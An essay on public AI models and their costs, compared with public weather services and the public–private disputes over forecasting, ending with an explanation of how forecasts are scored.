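A modern AI chip performs perhaps 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so training the larger Apertus model takes about 5.8 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that costs about $15 million, excluding salaries, text preparation and failed experiments.

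Spain's ALIA project has released a 40-billion-parameter model, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained on a public machine with an emphasis on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. In the United States, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes the OLMo models and publishes their data and code. Ai2 is only partly a public case, since the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, promised it $75 million in 2025 and the chip maker Nvidia promised $77 million. *Rewiring Democracy Now*, an article on Apertus, points out that Ai2 depends on Google and Nvidia for computing and that, unlike the Swiss and Spanish projects, it is not under public control.

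Singapore took a cheaper route. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch but built later ones by further training open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba in South-East Asian languages. It also helped develop tests covering Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. A country that mainly wants a model to work well in its own languages may get most of what it needs this way, although it would depend on foreign companies to keep releasing weights.

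OpenEuroLLM, the largest European project, has twenty member institutions and more than 10 million chip-hours on four of Europe's public supercomputers. So far it has released many small reference models, whose quality Tan and colleagues call "unremarkable" compared with companies' open-weight models. Their judgment carries weight because their paper argues for public AI and one of them receives funding from the project.

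| Project | Largest model | Training text | Estimated computing cost | Main sources of money and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | $15 million | Swiss public institutions |
| ALIA | 40 billion | Over 9 trillion | $5 million | Spanish government |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | $3 million | Ai2's donors, US government, Nvidia, Google |
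| OpenEuroLLM | Small models so far | Varies | $25 million for all its chip-hours | European Union and member states |
| SEA-LION | Adapts companies' models | Mostly regional languages | Far less than training from scratch | Singapore government |

The costs in the table all come from the same rough method as the Apertus estimate and could easily be wrong by half, but they are still tiny by industry standards. Sam Altman said GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Meta's capital spending in 2024, much of it on servers and data centres, was about $39 billion, so it spent roughly the equivalent of ECMWF's core budget every day.

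Public money buys larger machines than these training runs suggest. The European Union's supercomputing body has signed a €387.8 million contract for a new AI supercomputer in Finland, according to LUMI, the centre that will house it. But the machine will have many users, and Europe has tended to divide computing time among projects. Tan and colleagues list separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and conclude that this division left no single project with enough computing power for a frontier model.

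European governments faced the same problem with weather and solved it by pooling money in one centre, though Britain, France and Germany still run their own global models. Pooling was easier for weather because every member needed the same product. A forecast of the global atmosphere is as useful to Finland as to Portugal, whereas each country's first reason for funding a language model is often its own language. European projects have lately moved towards single models that cover many languages, which gives governments more reason to pool their money.

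Publicly funded computing has done better with models other than general-purpose chatbots. LAION, a German nonprofit, used public supercomputers to train models that match pictures or sounds with text. According to Tan and colleagues, these models equalled or beat similar ones from the leading companies at release. People downloaded LAION's sound model 14 million times in January 2026, compared with six million monthly downloads for Meta's small Llama 3.1 model and 170,000 for the small version of OLMo 3. Downloads are a poor count of users, since one company's automatic systems can fetch the same file thousands of times, but a gap this wide probably reflects some difference in use.

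### How far behind the frontier

Open-weight models in general are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model scored 368.

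Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. All these methods leave out models that the companies have built but not released.

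A company made each of the open-weight models that Raschka names. The public models are much further back, as a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows. By Raschka's measure that model was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so by the same rule of thumb its training took

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations

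Apertus came out more than a year after Meta's 2024 model and was trained with a sixth of the computation. Even if OpenEuroLLM put all of its 10 million chip-hours into one model, it would use less than a third of the computation Meta did.

The number of calculations used in training is only a proxy for a model's ability, because better data and methods let newer models do more with fewer calculations. Among these projects, OLMo 3 is the best evidence of that. Ai2 reported that its 32-billion-parameter model came close to an Alibaba model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. The Apertus team reported that its 70-billion-parameter model, before post-training, did about as well on standard language tests as Meta's model of the same size from July 2024. At its release, Apertus was therefore more than a year behind a mid-sized model that was itself behind the frontier.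 A reasonable guess is that public general-purpose models trail the best closed ones by well over a year, compared with three to ten months for the best open-weight models.

The lag matters more for some uses than others. In Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, describes a company that used it to build a system for answering tax questions in Zurich. Schlag was surprised at how well the system worked and found that it rarely made things up. An older model can answer questions from a fixed set of official documents. Writing complicated software or doing long research depends much more on the model's ability, and people who need that will go elsewhere if the public service runs only a public model.

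A government could get round this by running a company's open-weight model. The model would be a few months behind the frontier, but the government would pay nothing for training. It would also know less about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Companies could also stop releasing weights at any time. Training a public model is therefore easier to justify as insurance, or to serve research and neglected languages, than as the cheapest way to give the public a good chatbot.

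### One forecast for everyone, one answer for each request

ECMWF computes each forecast once and then delivers copies. In 2025 it delivered 19.8 petabytes through its main delivery service, plus 9.6 petabytes of free downloads. If twice as many people used the forecast, delivery would cost more, but the supercomputer would not need to do any more computing. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

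The weights of a language model are non-rival too, but its answers mostly are not. Two people who ask different questions need two separate computations, and a chip that is busy with one has less capacity for the other. The yearly cost of a public service is roughly

fixed cost + (users × tokens per user × price per token)

For a forecast the second part is close to zero. For a language model it can become almost the whole bill.

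A public service with 10 million users, each making ten requests a day of 1,000 tokens (question and answer combined), would process 100 billion tokens a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost $36.5 million a year, a third of ECMWF's core spending. In less than five months, answering requests would cost more than training Apertus did.

Each user might instead give the model one long task a day, such as fixing a program or comparing a stack of contracts. A model working as an agent reads files, tries things and checks the results, which can easily take a million tokens. The same 10 million users would then need 3,650 trillion tokens a year, at a cost of $3.65 billion, or about 33 times ECMWF's core spending. That volume, 10 trillion tokens a day, is realistic, since Google reported in October 2025 that it was processing about 1,300 trillion a month, or more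 than 40 trillion a day.

The price per token varies greatly between models:

| Yearly cost for 10 million users | $0.20 per million tokens | $1 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short requests a day | $7 million | $37 million | $183 million |
| One agent task a day | $730 million | $3.7 billion | $18 billion |

The left-hand column is plausible for a small model and the right-hand one for a leading model. Actual bills depend on how much text the model reads and how much it writes, because providers charge less for reading, and agents mostly read. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. Another was two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If the leading model cost $5 per million tokens, a service using a model at 30% of that price would pay about $5.5 billion for the agent tasks instead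 of $18 billion. Using a model slightly behind the frontier would therefore save far more on inference than any of the public projects has spent on training.

Falling prices will help, but people find more uses for a cheaper model. The move from short questions to agent tasks multiplied the tokens per user by 100, so the price per token would have to fall by 99% to keep the cost per user the same.

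The contrast with forecasting is one of degree. A language service can store and reuse its answers to very common questions, and weather centres do some computing on request, including the work member states run on their quarter of ECMWF's machine. AI forecasting may increase computing on request, because ECMWF's AI model uses up to 1,000 times less energy than its physics-based one, and NOAA expects its own AI model to produce a global forecast in seconds. Companies and even individuals could then run their own forecasts. But a language service can still reuse less of its work, because few people want the same paragraph edited, while most people in a city want the same forecast for tomorrow.

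### Ways to ration inference

Each answer uses computing power, so a public service must either limit use or have a budget that grows with it. The simplest limit is to publish the weights without running the model for the public. The government then pays only for training, and users run the model on their own computers or pay a host. For example, Swisscom, the Swiss telecommunications company, offers its business customers access to Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

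Publishing a model's weights can shorten the wait for access, because competing hosts can add capacity that the developer lacks. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing power. The company planned to release the weights within days so that others could run the model on their own machines. Private companies, then, ration inference too. Publishing the weights doesn't help people who can't afford the hosts' prices.

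The Public AI Inference Utility relies on donations instead. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electricity company. People can use it through a chat website, and programmers can send it requests from their own software. According to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the system passes each request to one of several computer clusters donated by governments and companies, and users don't need to know which country the answer came from. Jourdan's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business was the first to help with hosting, after an introduction by the Apertus team.

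For its launch month, September 2025, the Utility set aside over 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* describes this as about what a city the size of Geneva uses in a month. It equals about 160 chips running continuously for 30 days, or an average of eight per cluster. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this would have cost about $290,000 for the month, or $3.5 million a year.

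Geneva has about 200,000 people. Serving 10 million on the same basis would cost around $170 million a year, almost five times the estimate for short requests at $1 per million tokens. Part of the difference may be that the Utility was guessing at demand and reserved more than it needed. Idle time is another likely reason. A chip can work on many requests at once, and commercial hosts keep their prices low by keeping their chips busy. A small service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and it has to pay for them or rely on donors even when they sit idle. Public inference would therefore be cheaper per answer if several countries shared one pool of chips, or if governments bought tokens from commercial hosts at the market price.

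Donations suit a pilot, since a few companies that want publicity or customers could cover a city's use at $3.5 million a year. But $170 million is a lot to ask for, and donations could not cover the agent scenario. The Utility seems to be aware of this. It encourages institutions that want it to host a model to help find donors, and accepts money or computers from them. Public AI promised developers inference that would stay "free (or at least extremely cheap)", and it was also preparing a "Plus" mode for contributors only, which would give people a reason to help with the cost.

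A quota makes a public budget predictable. The $36.5 million in the example buys each of 10 million people 10,000 tokens a day. That is plenty for questions about a tax form or a child's homework, but a single million-token task would use up 100 days of it. The quota has to count tokens, or preferably computing time, because if it counted requests, a few people running agents could use most of the budget while staying within their quotas. Governments can also restrict free use to certain people or purposes. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, for example, gives researchers shared access to open-weight models to study how the models work inside. That does nothing for the general public, but it is affordable and helps people whom commercial services serve badly, since an ordinary API does not give access to a model's internals.

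Fees are the obvious way to pay for use above the quota. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses that governments financed through dues on passing ships, and ECMWF now charges customers for guaranteed delivery of free data. Charging is easier to defend for inference than for weather data, because an extra million tokens costs money to produce. A price equal to that cost discourages only uses worth less than the computing power they consume. Some people with worthwhile uses may have too little money to pay it, but a free allowance covers much of their need.

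A free allowance, with any use above it charged at cost, looks like the best of these arrangements for a service open to everyone. The government would still have to decide how large the allowance should be and how good a model to buy, decisions that a weather service never has to make. If the allowance stays at 10,000 tokens a day while private customers hand whole projects to agents, the public service will be useful mainly for short questions.

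## Where the public service stops and the market begins

A free allowance of AI would overlap with subscriptions that companies already sell. Weather services have had the same problem since the 1940s, and most of the rules meant to solve it have led to new disputes.

### The American promise not to compete

In a 1948 letter quoted in *Public-Private Provision of Weather and Climate Services* (Pielke, 2003), the US Weather Bureau told its offices to compare each request for a special forecast with similar cases in engineering or law. If a client would normally hire a private engineer or lawyer for similar work, the request probably belonged with a private meteorologist. Five years later a government committee, with six of its eight members from the private sector, found the letter unclear and recommended cancelling it.

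The most disputed rule is in the National Weather Service's *1991 Policy Statement on the Weather Service/Private Sector Roles*, which the agency wrote jointly with the privatisation branch of the White House budget office. The agency promised to "not compete with the private sector" where companies provided a service or could provide it, unless the law directed otherwise. One comment on the draft had suggested limiting the promise to services that were already available. Including services that companies could provide caused most of the trouble, because they could provide nearly everything. The same document required the agency to issue forecasts for the general public, aviation, shipping, farming and power companies.

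The National Research Council found that people interpreted the promise in two ways. Some companies thought it stopped the agency from giving the general public any information that a company could supply. The agency thought it could serve the public as long as it did not customise forecasts for individual clients. For example, it would turn away a ski resort that wanted its own forecast.

Federal law supports the agency's reading. The 1890 act that created the service requires it to forecast the weather, and later laws require agencies to publish their information widely. The National Research Council pointed out that a policy statement cannot override a statute. In the late 1990s the companies' trade association tried and failed to have the promise written into law.

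Pielke traces the dispute to the 1890 act, which gives the agency two jobs, protecting the public and helping the economy. Either job would be fairly easy to turn into a rule on its own, but the two conflict because a free forecast may help farmers while taking business from a company that sells them forecasts.

A company with a complaint could write to the head of the weather service, who would investigate and report back, but nobody outside the government had a say in the result. Pielke's claim that the policy had no way of resolving disputes is therefore only slightly overstated.

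### What the companies complained about

For *Fair Weather*, the National Research Council invited everyone in the weather enterprise to send examples of conflicts from the previous five years. Eleven companies and a trade association replied, and two of the companies supplied half the examples. The examples are a poor guide to how common the conflicts were, but *Fair Weather* printed the complaints with the government's replies, and together they show what the two sides were arguing about.

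One company began developing an index of ultraviolet radiation in 1994 and objected when the weather service produced its own. The service replied that the Environmental Protection Agency had asked for an index in 1993 because skin cancer was increasing. The weather service covered 58 cities and refused a later request to cover 160. It gave companies the data to make indexes for everywhere else.

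Another company objected to free forecasts for seven and 14 days ahead. It quoted Joel Myers of AccuWeather, a large private forecaster, who had asked whether the government would extend its forecasts to 28 days and expect companies "to sell the 29th day". The agency answered that it had to forecast as far ahead as the science allowed. On that view, every improvement in the public forecast can take away something companies sell.

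In 1999 the agency began putting coloured maps of tornado, hail and wind reports on its website. A company that sold similar maps to insurers estimated that it lost $15,000 to $20,000 a year. Although the company considered its own maps better, many clients cancelled because the government's were free. But the National Research Council received little quantitative evidence that the agency's actions had harmed companies financially.

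The most serious case followed Tropical Storm Allison, which hit Houston in June 2001. The agency's flood forecast for one waterway was 6 to 12 feet too low. An official review recommended that the agency talk to the county about its role in a project to forecast floods on small waterways. A company that sold such forecasts complained of "direct competition". Under the company's reading of the 1991 promise, the agency could not have corrected a dangerous weakness in its own warnings.

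The companies were right about at least one complaint. A local forecast office had offered specialised services to newspapers, and the agency agreed that this was inappropriate.

### A procedure instead of a boundary

The council concluded that any fixed division of work would soon be out of date. It also rejected the idea that the government should leave a service to companies whenever they could provide it. Companies can do much of what the government properly does, and they decline to offer many services because other work pays better. When Congress told the weather service to stop making certain farm forecasts, some state governments took over part of the work, but nobody took over the rest.

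The council considered a set of economic principles that Joseph Stiglitz, Peter Orszag and Jonathan Orszag had written for a computer industry association in 2000. Under these principles, the government's online activities got a green light if they published public data, a yellow light if they added specialised value to it, and a red light if they entered a market where companies were already active. The council found the principles too general to settle a case like the ultraviolet index, which is both public health information and a specialised product.

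It recommended that the agency adopt a procedure for deciding what to offer, set up an independent advisory committee, and develop a way to drop products the public did not need. Before handing a product to companies, officials should ask whether safety would suffer, whether any company wanted the work, whether several were likely to compete for it, and what would happen to users if the supply stopped.

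NOAA adopted its *Policy on Partnerships in the Provision of Environmental Information* in December 2004 after receiving 1,473 comments. The policy promises notice of significant changes, a chance to comment, and "due consideration" of what companies can do, but it makes no general promise to stay out of their markets. After some companies objected, NOAA said in *Partnerships in the Provision of Environmental Information* (2005) that it had "no intent to displace" them and proposed clearer wording. Of the 139 comments on that proposal, 119 opposed restricting or privatising NOAA's services.

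The final 2006 version of the policy says NOAA will avoid duplication and competition "in areas not related to the NOAA mission". One commenter had asked how any information NOAA collects could be unrelated to its mission. The agency's mission includes supporting the economy, so the restriction has little force.

In practice the agency still limits its service according to who the customer is. The National Weather Service's *Policy Regarding Public and Private Sector Roles* says that a marine forecast tailored to one shipping company would be inappropriate. An internal committee reviews complaints from outside, so the government still rules on disputes in which it is a party.

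In *Three Policies Shape Enterprise Value*, Hooke (2022) calls the 2003 report "hugely influential", although it has no legal force. Hooke also thinks the old rules of engagement work less well now, because government, companies and universities have expanded their abilities at different rates. A procedure can adapt to such changes better than a boundary can, but it gives a company little certainty about what the government will offer in five years.

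### The 2005 bill and the call to commercialise

Some companies preferred a law. In April 2005 Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, home to AccuWeather and more than a dozen other weather companies, introduced the National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005. It would have barred the government from providing any weather product or service that companies provided or could provide. The ban had exceptions for severe weather forecasts and warnings, services companies were unwilling or unable to provide, and duties under international aviation agreements.

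These exceptions were narrower than they looked. The bill gave the weather service the job of collecting observations and preparing "core forecast information", but did not exempt either from the ban. Its definition of a product or service also included any device that senses weather data. Read literally, the bill could have stopped the government from running a weather station that a company could run.

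The bill's supporters complained, reasonably, that the agency sometimes withheld important information, such as snowfall reports and readings from hurricane reconnaissance flights (Nextgov, *Santorum*, 2005). The bill would have required the agency to publish everything in real time, to everyone at once. But it would also have barred officials from commenting on a forecast unless they published their comments the same way. A lawyer for the weather service's employees warned that this could end television interviews with hurricane forecasters (Next TV, *Storm Clouds Over Washington*).

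In ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005), an AccuWeather executive complained of having to compete with the government as well as other companies. The head of a pilots' association answered that taxpayers had already paid for the forecasts and should not have to pay again. Both sides conceded that the bill was too rigid to pass, according to Next TV, and Congress never passed it.

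In 2023 the Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy plan also known as Project 2025, revived the idea by recommending that the weather service focus on gathering data and fully commercialise its forecasting. AccuWeather said in 2024 that it disagreed. The company had wanted the government to stop competing for its customers, but it also bases its own forecasts partly on the government's work.

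### Weather services that sold to their competitors

In the United States, private weather companies mostly complained about the public weather service's free products. Several European weather services sold data to private forecasters while competing with them for customers, so the services had a motive and the means to treat those companies badly. Weiss describes three cases in *Borders in Cyberspace*.

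In Switzerland, a private forecaster alleged that the national service sold data to its own commercial arm at a nominal price. In 1998 the competition authority ruled that the service dominated the market and had to offer other companies, without discrimination, all the data and products it used for its own services.

Equal access also has to cover quality. Between June and December 1999, the Finnish Meteorological Institute deliberately degraded the radar images it contributed to a joint Scandinavian product that private companies bought. The images contained false signals that users mistook for rain, while the institute itself used the good images. Weiss believes the institute was trying to drive the companies out of business. The Finnish competition authority found that the institute had abused its dominant position and recommended a fine of about €33,500.

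Private forecasters may struggle to compete with a public service even when both get the same data at the same price. In 2001 the magazine *Der Spiegel* accused Germany's national weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), of undercutting private firms by selling finished forecasts to broadcasters for no more than it charged private forecasters for the raw data.

Suppose a weather service charges everyone, including its own commercial arm, 100 for data, and turning that data into a broadcast forecast costs another 50. A private company has to charge at least 150 to cover its costs. If the commercial arm sells the finished forecast for 100, a company that matches the price loses 50 on every sale. The commercial arm loses 50 as well, but the taxpayer covers its loss. A rule on equal access therefore needs to require separate accounts for the commercial arm, so that a regulator can see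 whether it covers its costs.

A government can also split off the commercial arm, as the Dutch did. Finland announced similar plans, and a Swedish government agency recommended the same. The agency also wanted other government departments to stop giving work to the weather service without competition. Separation removes the motive to mistreat competitors, but only for tailored services. It does not settle what the public part should give away, which was the subject of the next German dispute.

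### The German weather app

In June 2015 the DWD released a free phone app without advertising. Besides official warnings, it included local forecasts, rain radar, satellite pictures and tide tables, and it quickly gained a considerable share of the market. WetterOnline, a private company, sued. It had offered its own app since 2013, in a free version with advertising and a paid version without.

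A court in Bonn decided for WetterOnline in 2017, an appeal court in Cologne reversed that in 2018, and Germany's highest civil court restored the first result in March 2020. Under that last ruling, the Bundesgerichtshof's *WarnWetter-App* (2020), the DWD may give the public free warnings of dangerous weather, but not free general weather information when there is nothing to warn about. The court reasoned that a public body that goes beyond its legal tasks is acting as a business, so unfair competition rules apply. DW's *German court bans free weather app* (2020) explains that an app with general forecasts would have to carry advertising or cost money.

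The result is odd, because Germany had made the DWD's data free in 2017, as a report to the Deutscher Bundestag (2021) describes. The DWD could not turn its own data into a free app for the public, although any company could.

*Fair Weather* had reached the opposite conclusion for the United States. Forecasters must make an ordinary forecast before they know whether to issue a warning, so the public has already paid for it and might as well have it. There is also a safety argument, since people who open an app every day to check for rain are more likely to have it on their phones when a storm comes. The German ruling protects companies from a subsidised competitor, but it makes the warning app less useful on ordinary days.

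### Five rules and their weaknesses

| Rule | Where governments tried or proposed it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The government offers only what companies cannot | US policy of 1991; US bill of 2005 | Companies could provide almost everything |
| Some products are free and others are not | Germany, 2020 | The free warnings and the paid forecasts come from the same work |
| The government serves the general public but no individual client | US practice | Specialised customers also use the general product |
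| Competitors get the same inputs as the government's own commercial arm | Switzerland, 1998 | A supplier can still degrade the data or sell the finished product too cheaply |
| The government consults companies before it changes a service | US policy since 2004 | The agency makes the final decision and reviews complaints about it |

The American approach of dividing forecasting by customer, with the agency serving the public and companies serving individual clients, has probably worked best because tailoring a forecast takes extra work. Someone has to find out what a ski resort needs, adjust the forecast for its slopes and answer the manager's questions. The agency can decline to do this without taking anything away from the public.

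A language model removes most of that extra work, because the user does the tailoring. An employee of a shipping company can paste in a route, a cargo list and a set of port rules and ask for a plan. A student can use the same model to check an essay. The shipping company gets a specialised product even though the public body made nothing specifically for it.

A private weather forecaster complained that the electricity company Idaho Power would not buy its forecasts because a government meteorologist supplied tailored ones for free. The weather service replied that Idaho Power was using standard forecasts, available to anyone, in its own model of electricity demand. If the agency is right, a specialised customer had tailored the public product for itself, as customers would normally do with language models.

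Drawing the line between public and commercial services by product would not work much better. If a government restricted its model from drafting contracts to protect companies that sell legal software, the model also couldn't help a tenant who wanted to draft a lease. The test of what companies can provide would rule out a public general-purpose chatbot, since companies already offer several.

The Dutch government adopted a milder version of that test. Public bodies may offer extra information services only if the public needs them and no company provides them or is likely to do so soon. Applied to AI, this rule would allow public models in neglected languages and tools that let researchers study a model's internals, but not a public rival to ChatGPT.

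Equal access carries over better from weather forecasting to foundation models. A public body that publishes its model's weights gives every competitor the same file it uses itself, so it could not easily do what the Finnish institute did with its radar images. But German-style undercutting could still happen with inference. If the government pays for the chips behind its own chatbot while other hosts of the same model have to buy their own, those hosts cannot match its price. One solution is to let people spend their free allowance with any host that meets a set standard. The government would then pay for use of the model without favouring its own service.

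The same problem arises when a private company both owns a model and sells applications. It might charge a software firm $30 for the tokens a typical customer uses in a month, and sell its own finished product for $20. The neutrality rules that Ramzanali and Rajan propose for private models would have to cover this kind of pricing as well as open discrimination.

A free daily allowance, with a charge for heavier use, sets the limit by quantity, so no one has to judge who the user is or what the work is for. A company could pool its employees' allowances, but if they were sized for short questions, they would be too small to run a business on. The limit would need regular revision, and each increase would restart the dispute over the 29th day.

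### The case for a public option, and the case against

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen argue that a public model would guarantee access for everyone and set a standard that private services would have to beat. Their argument is strongest on control, because the owner of a free private chatbot can add advertising, weaken the free version or withdraw it, and users can only move to another company with similar incentives. A public model would give them another option. If it published its accounts, as ECMWF does, regulators could also see roughly what an answer costs to produce.

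Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group on economic regulation. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), he and Alex Pascal also warn the government against relying on a few contractors for a technology this important. They argue that a government with its own models and engineers could better judge what companies offer it, and could keep working if one of them withdrew.

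Public provision is opposed mainly by supporters of free markets, including think tanks such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute. Their best starting point is that companies already give chatbots away and publish open weights. Most people a public chatbot would serve therefore have something close to it, and often something better. In weather, by contrast, the government supplied public forecasts long before a large private industry existed.

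Opponents can also cite the European weather cases. A government that regulates AI companies while competing with them has a reason to favour its own product, and the Finnish institute shows that a respectable scientific agency can behave badly towards its competitors. Public services are hard to close. In 2003 the US weather service had no formal process for identifying products to drop. Some opponents also fear that officials would influence a public model's output.

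The point about free chatbots is a strong argument against a public service that copies them, but a much weaker one against public models for research or for languages that companies neglect. The argument about control supports having a public alternative ready, even if few people use it in normal times. Neither side's best argument directly supports a free general chatbot for everyone.

### Would a public model crowd out private investment?

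The main economic objection is that a public model would take customers from private developers, who would then invest less, so AI would improve more slowly. Some of the argument's premises are better supported than others.

It assumes that customers would switch to a public model even if that model were worse. The storm maps show that some would, since insurers and other clients switched to free maps even though the maker of the paid ones considered its own better. But people who use AI for difficult work have more to lose from a weaker model, so those who switched would mostly be people with simple needs, many of whom pay nothing now.

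The next premise is that the lost sales would be large. Take the public service with 10 million users from the earlier cost estimates, and suppose that one in 20 of them would otherwise have paid $20 a month for a private subscription. Companies would lose

10 million × 1/20 × $240 = $120 million a year

If every user would otherwise have paid, the loss would be $2.4 billion. A loss of that size would matter to the leading developers, though the lower figure would hardly affect them. They could lose far more if a free service ran long agent tasks for businesses. The loss would be smaller if the government bought its inference from private hosts or paid companies to use their models, because part of the public money would then return to the industry.

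Critics are partly right that lower profits mean less investment, since a company that pays for research out of current profits will have less to spend. But a company's incentive to invest depends on how much more it would earn with a better model than without one. Suppose a developer earns 100 from its present model and could earn 150 from a better one that costs 60 to develop. The better model would add only 50 to its earnings, so the company does not develop it.

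Now a public model appears that is as good as the company's present one, and the profit on the present model falls to 20. The better model would still earn 110, because the public model cannot match it. The improvement is now worth 90, so the company invests. If the public body copied the improvement quickly, the better model might earn only 60. The improvement would then be worth 40, and the company would not invest.

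How far the public model lags behind private ones therefore matters more than whether it exists. A public model that stays a year or more behind gives private developers a reason to keep ahead and some time to earn their money back, while one that matched each new private model within weeks would remove much of their reward. Several private competitors already push developers to improve, so a public model may add little pressure.

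The last premise is that the government would not make up for any private investment it displaced. In weather forecasting, the government did make up for it, because it built and paid for the core models itself. If a large public AI service reduced private research, the public projects could not replace that research on their present budgets.

Weather forecasting provides only limited evidence about whether a public foundation model would crowd out private companies. According to ABC News, American private forecasting had become a billion-dollar industry by 2005, even though public forecasts were free. But most of these companies built their products on the government's data and models, which saved them money. A free public foundation model would likewise lower costs for companies that make AI applications, but it would compete with the models that other companies have already paid to train.

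The German app is a closer comparison because WetterOnline had entered the market first. But the court decided that case on the DWD's legal powers and did not measure whether private companies had invested less.

Smaller developers are probably most at risk. A public model a year or more behind the frontier would compete most directly with cheap, mid-range models, and their makers have few other products to fall back on. Many governments want to encourage such companies at home. They could reduce the harm by hiring these companies to build or run parts of the public service, and by announcing well in advance what the service will offer free.

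## Scoring forecasts and scoring models

A customer choosing between a free service and a paid one needs to know how much better the paid one is. This is fairly easy to find out in weather forecasting, because anyone can soon compare the forecasts with the actual weather.

### The Brier score

A single day cannot prove a rain probability wrong. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecaster may just have been unlucky. Meteorologists therefore score many forecasts together, usually with a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For each of N days, take the forecast probability f and the outcome x, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. Then average the squared differences:

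Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25.

Suppose it rains on 5% of days. A forecaster who says 5% every day can expect a score of

0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0475

A forecaster who says 20% every day can expect

0.05 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.07

In general, if the true chance of rain is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is smallest when f equals p. Forecasters therefore cannot expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe. In the example, overstating the chance by 15 percentage points adds 0.15², or 0.0225, which is the whole difference between the two scores.

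Forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. Calibration alone is not enough. The forecaster who says 5% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A skill score therefore compares the forecasts with a baseline, usually the local average:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts / Brier score of the baseline)

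Always forecasting the local average gives a skill score of zero. Where it rains on 5% of days, always forecasting a 20% chance of rain gives a score of 1 − 0.07/0.0475, or about −47%, which is worse than forecasting the average.

The global forecasting centres also exchange scores, which they calculate by common WMO rules, over the same regions and against the same baseline. They send the scores every month to ECMWF, which publishes them side by side. Meteorologists know from scores like these, for example, that AI has improved hurricane forecasts.

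*Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a WMO project to find a fair way of comparing AI models with physics-based ones. It also describes ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, an open competition in forecasting the weather several weeks ahead. Entrants submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers.

### The Weather Channel's extra rain

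The best-known check on a private forecaster is Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). The Weather Channel kept no archive of its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied the ten-day forecast for one city in each American state from its website almost every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They dropped eight cities that were too far from a government weather station, and compared the remaining 169,163 forecasts, for 42 cities, with the stations' hourly readings.

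The company's same-day forecasts were about right when it gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but its low chances were much too high. It gave a same-day chance of 20% 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Over all same-day forecasts, the average chance was 23.2% and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, when the average chance was 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time. The same-day forecasts still had a skill of 36%, but skill was close to zero at seven days ahead and negative at eight and nine.

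The commercial explanation comes from the statistician Nate Silver. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes his argument that people hardly mind when predicted rain fails to arrive, but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from his book that Econlib reproduces, Silver calls the exaggeration deliberate and attributes it to economic incentives.

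Bickel and Kim, whom Rose also helped, suggest a more mundane cause. The company's forecasters edited the description of the weather, perhaps from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities. A program then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new description. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same forecast.

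The measurements show that the company overstated low chances of rain, but the motive is an inference. Rose's remark is good evidence that someone senior saw a commercial advantage in the bias, though weaker evidence that anyone designed the software to produce it.

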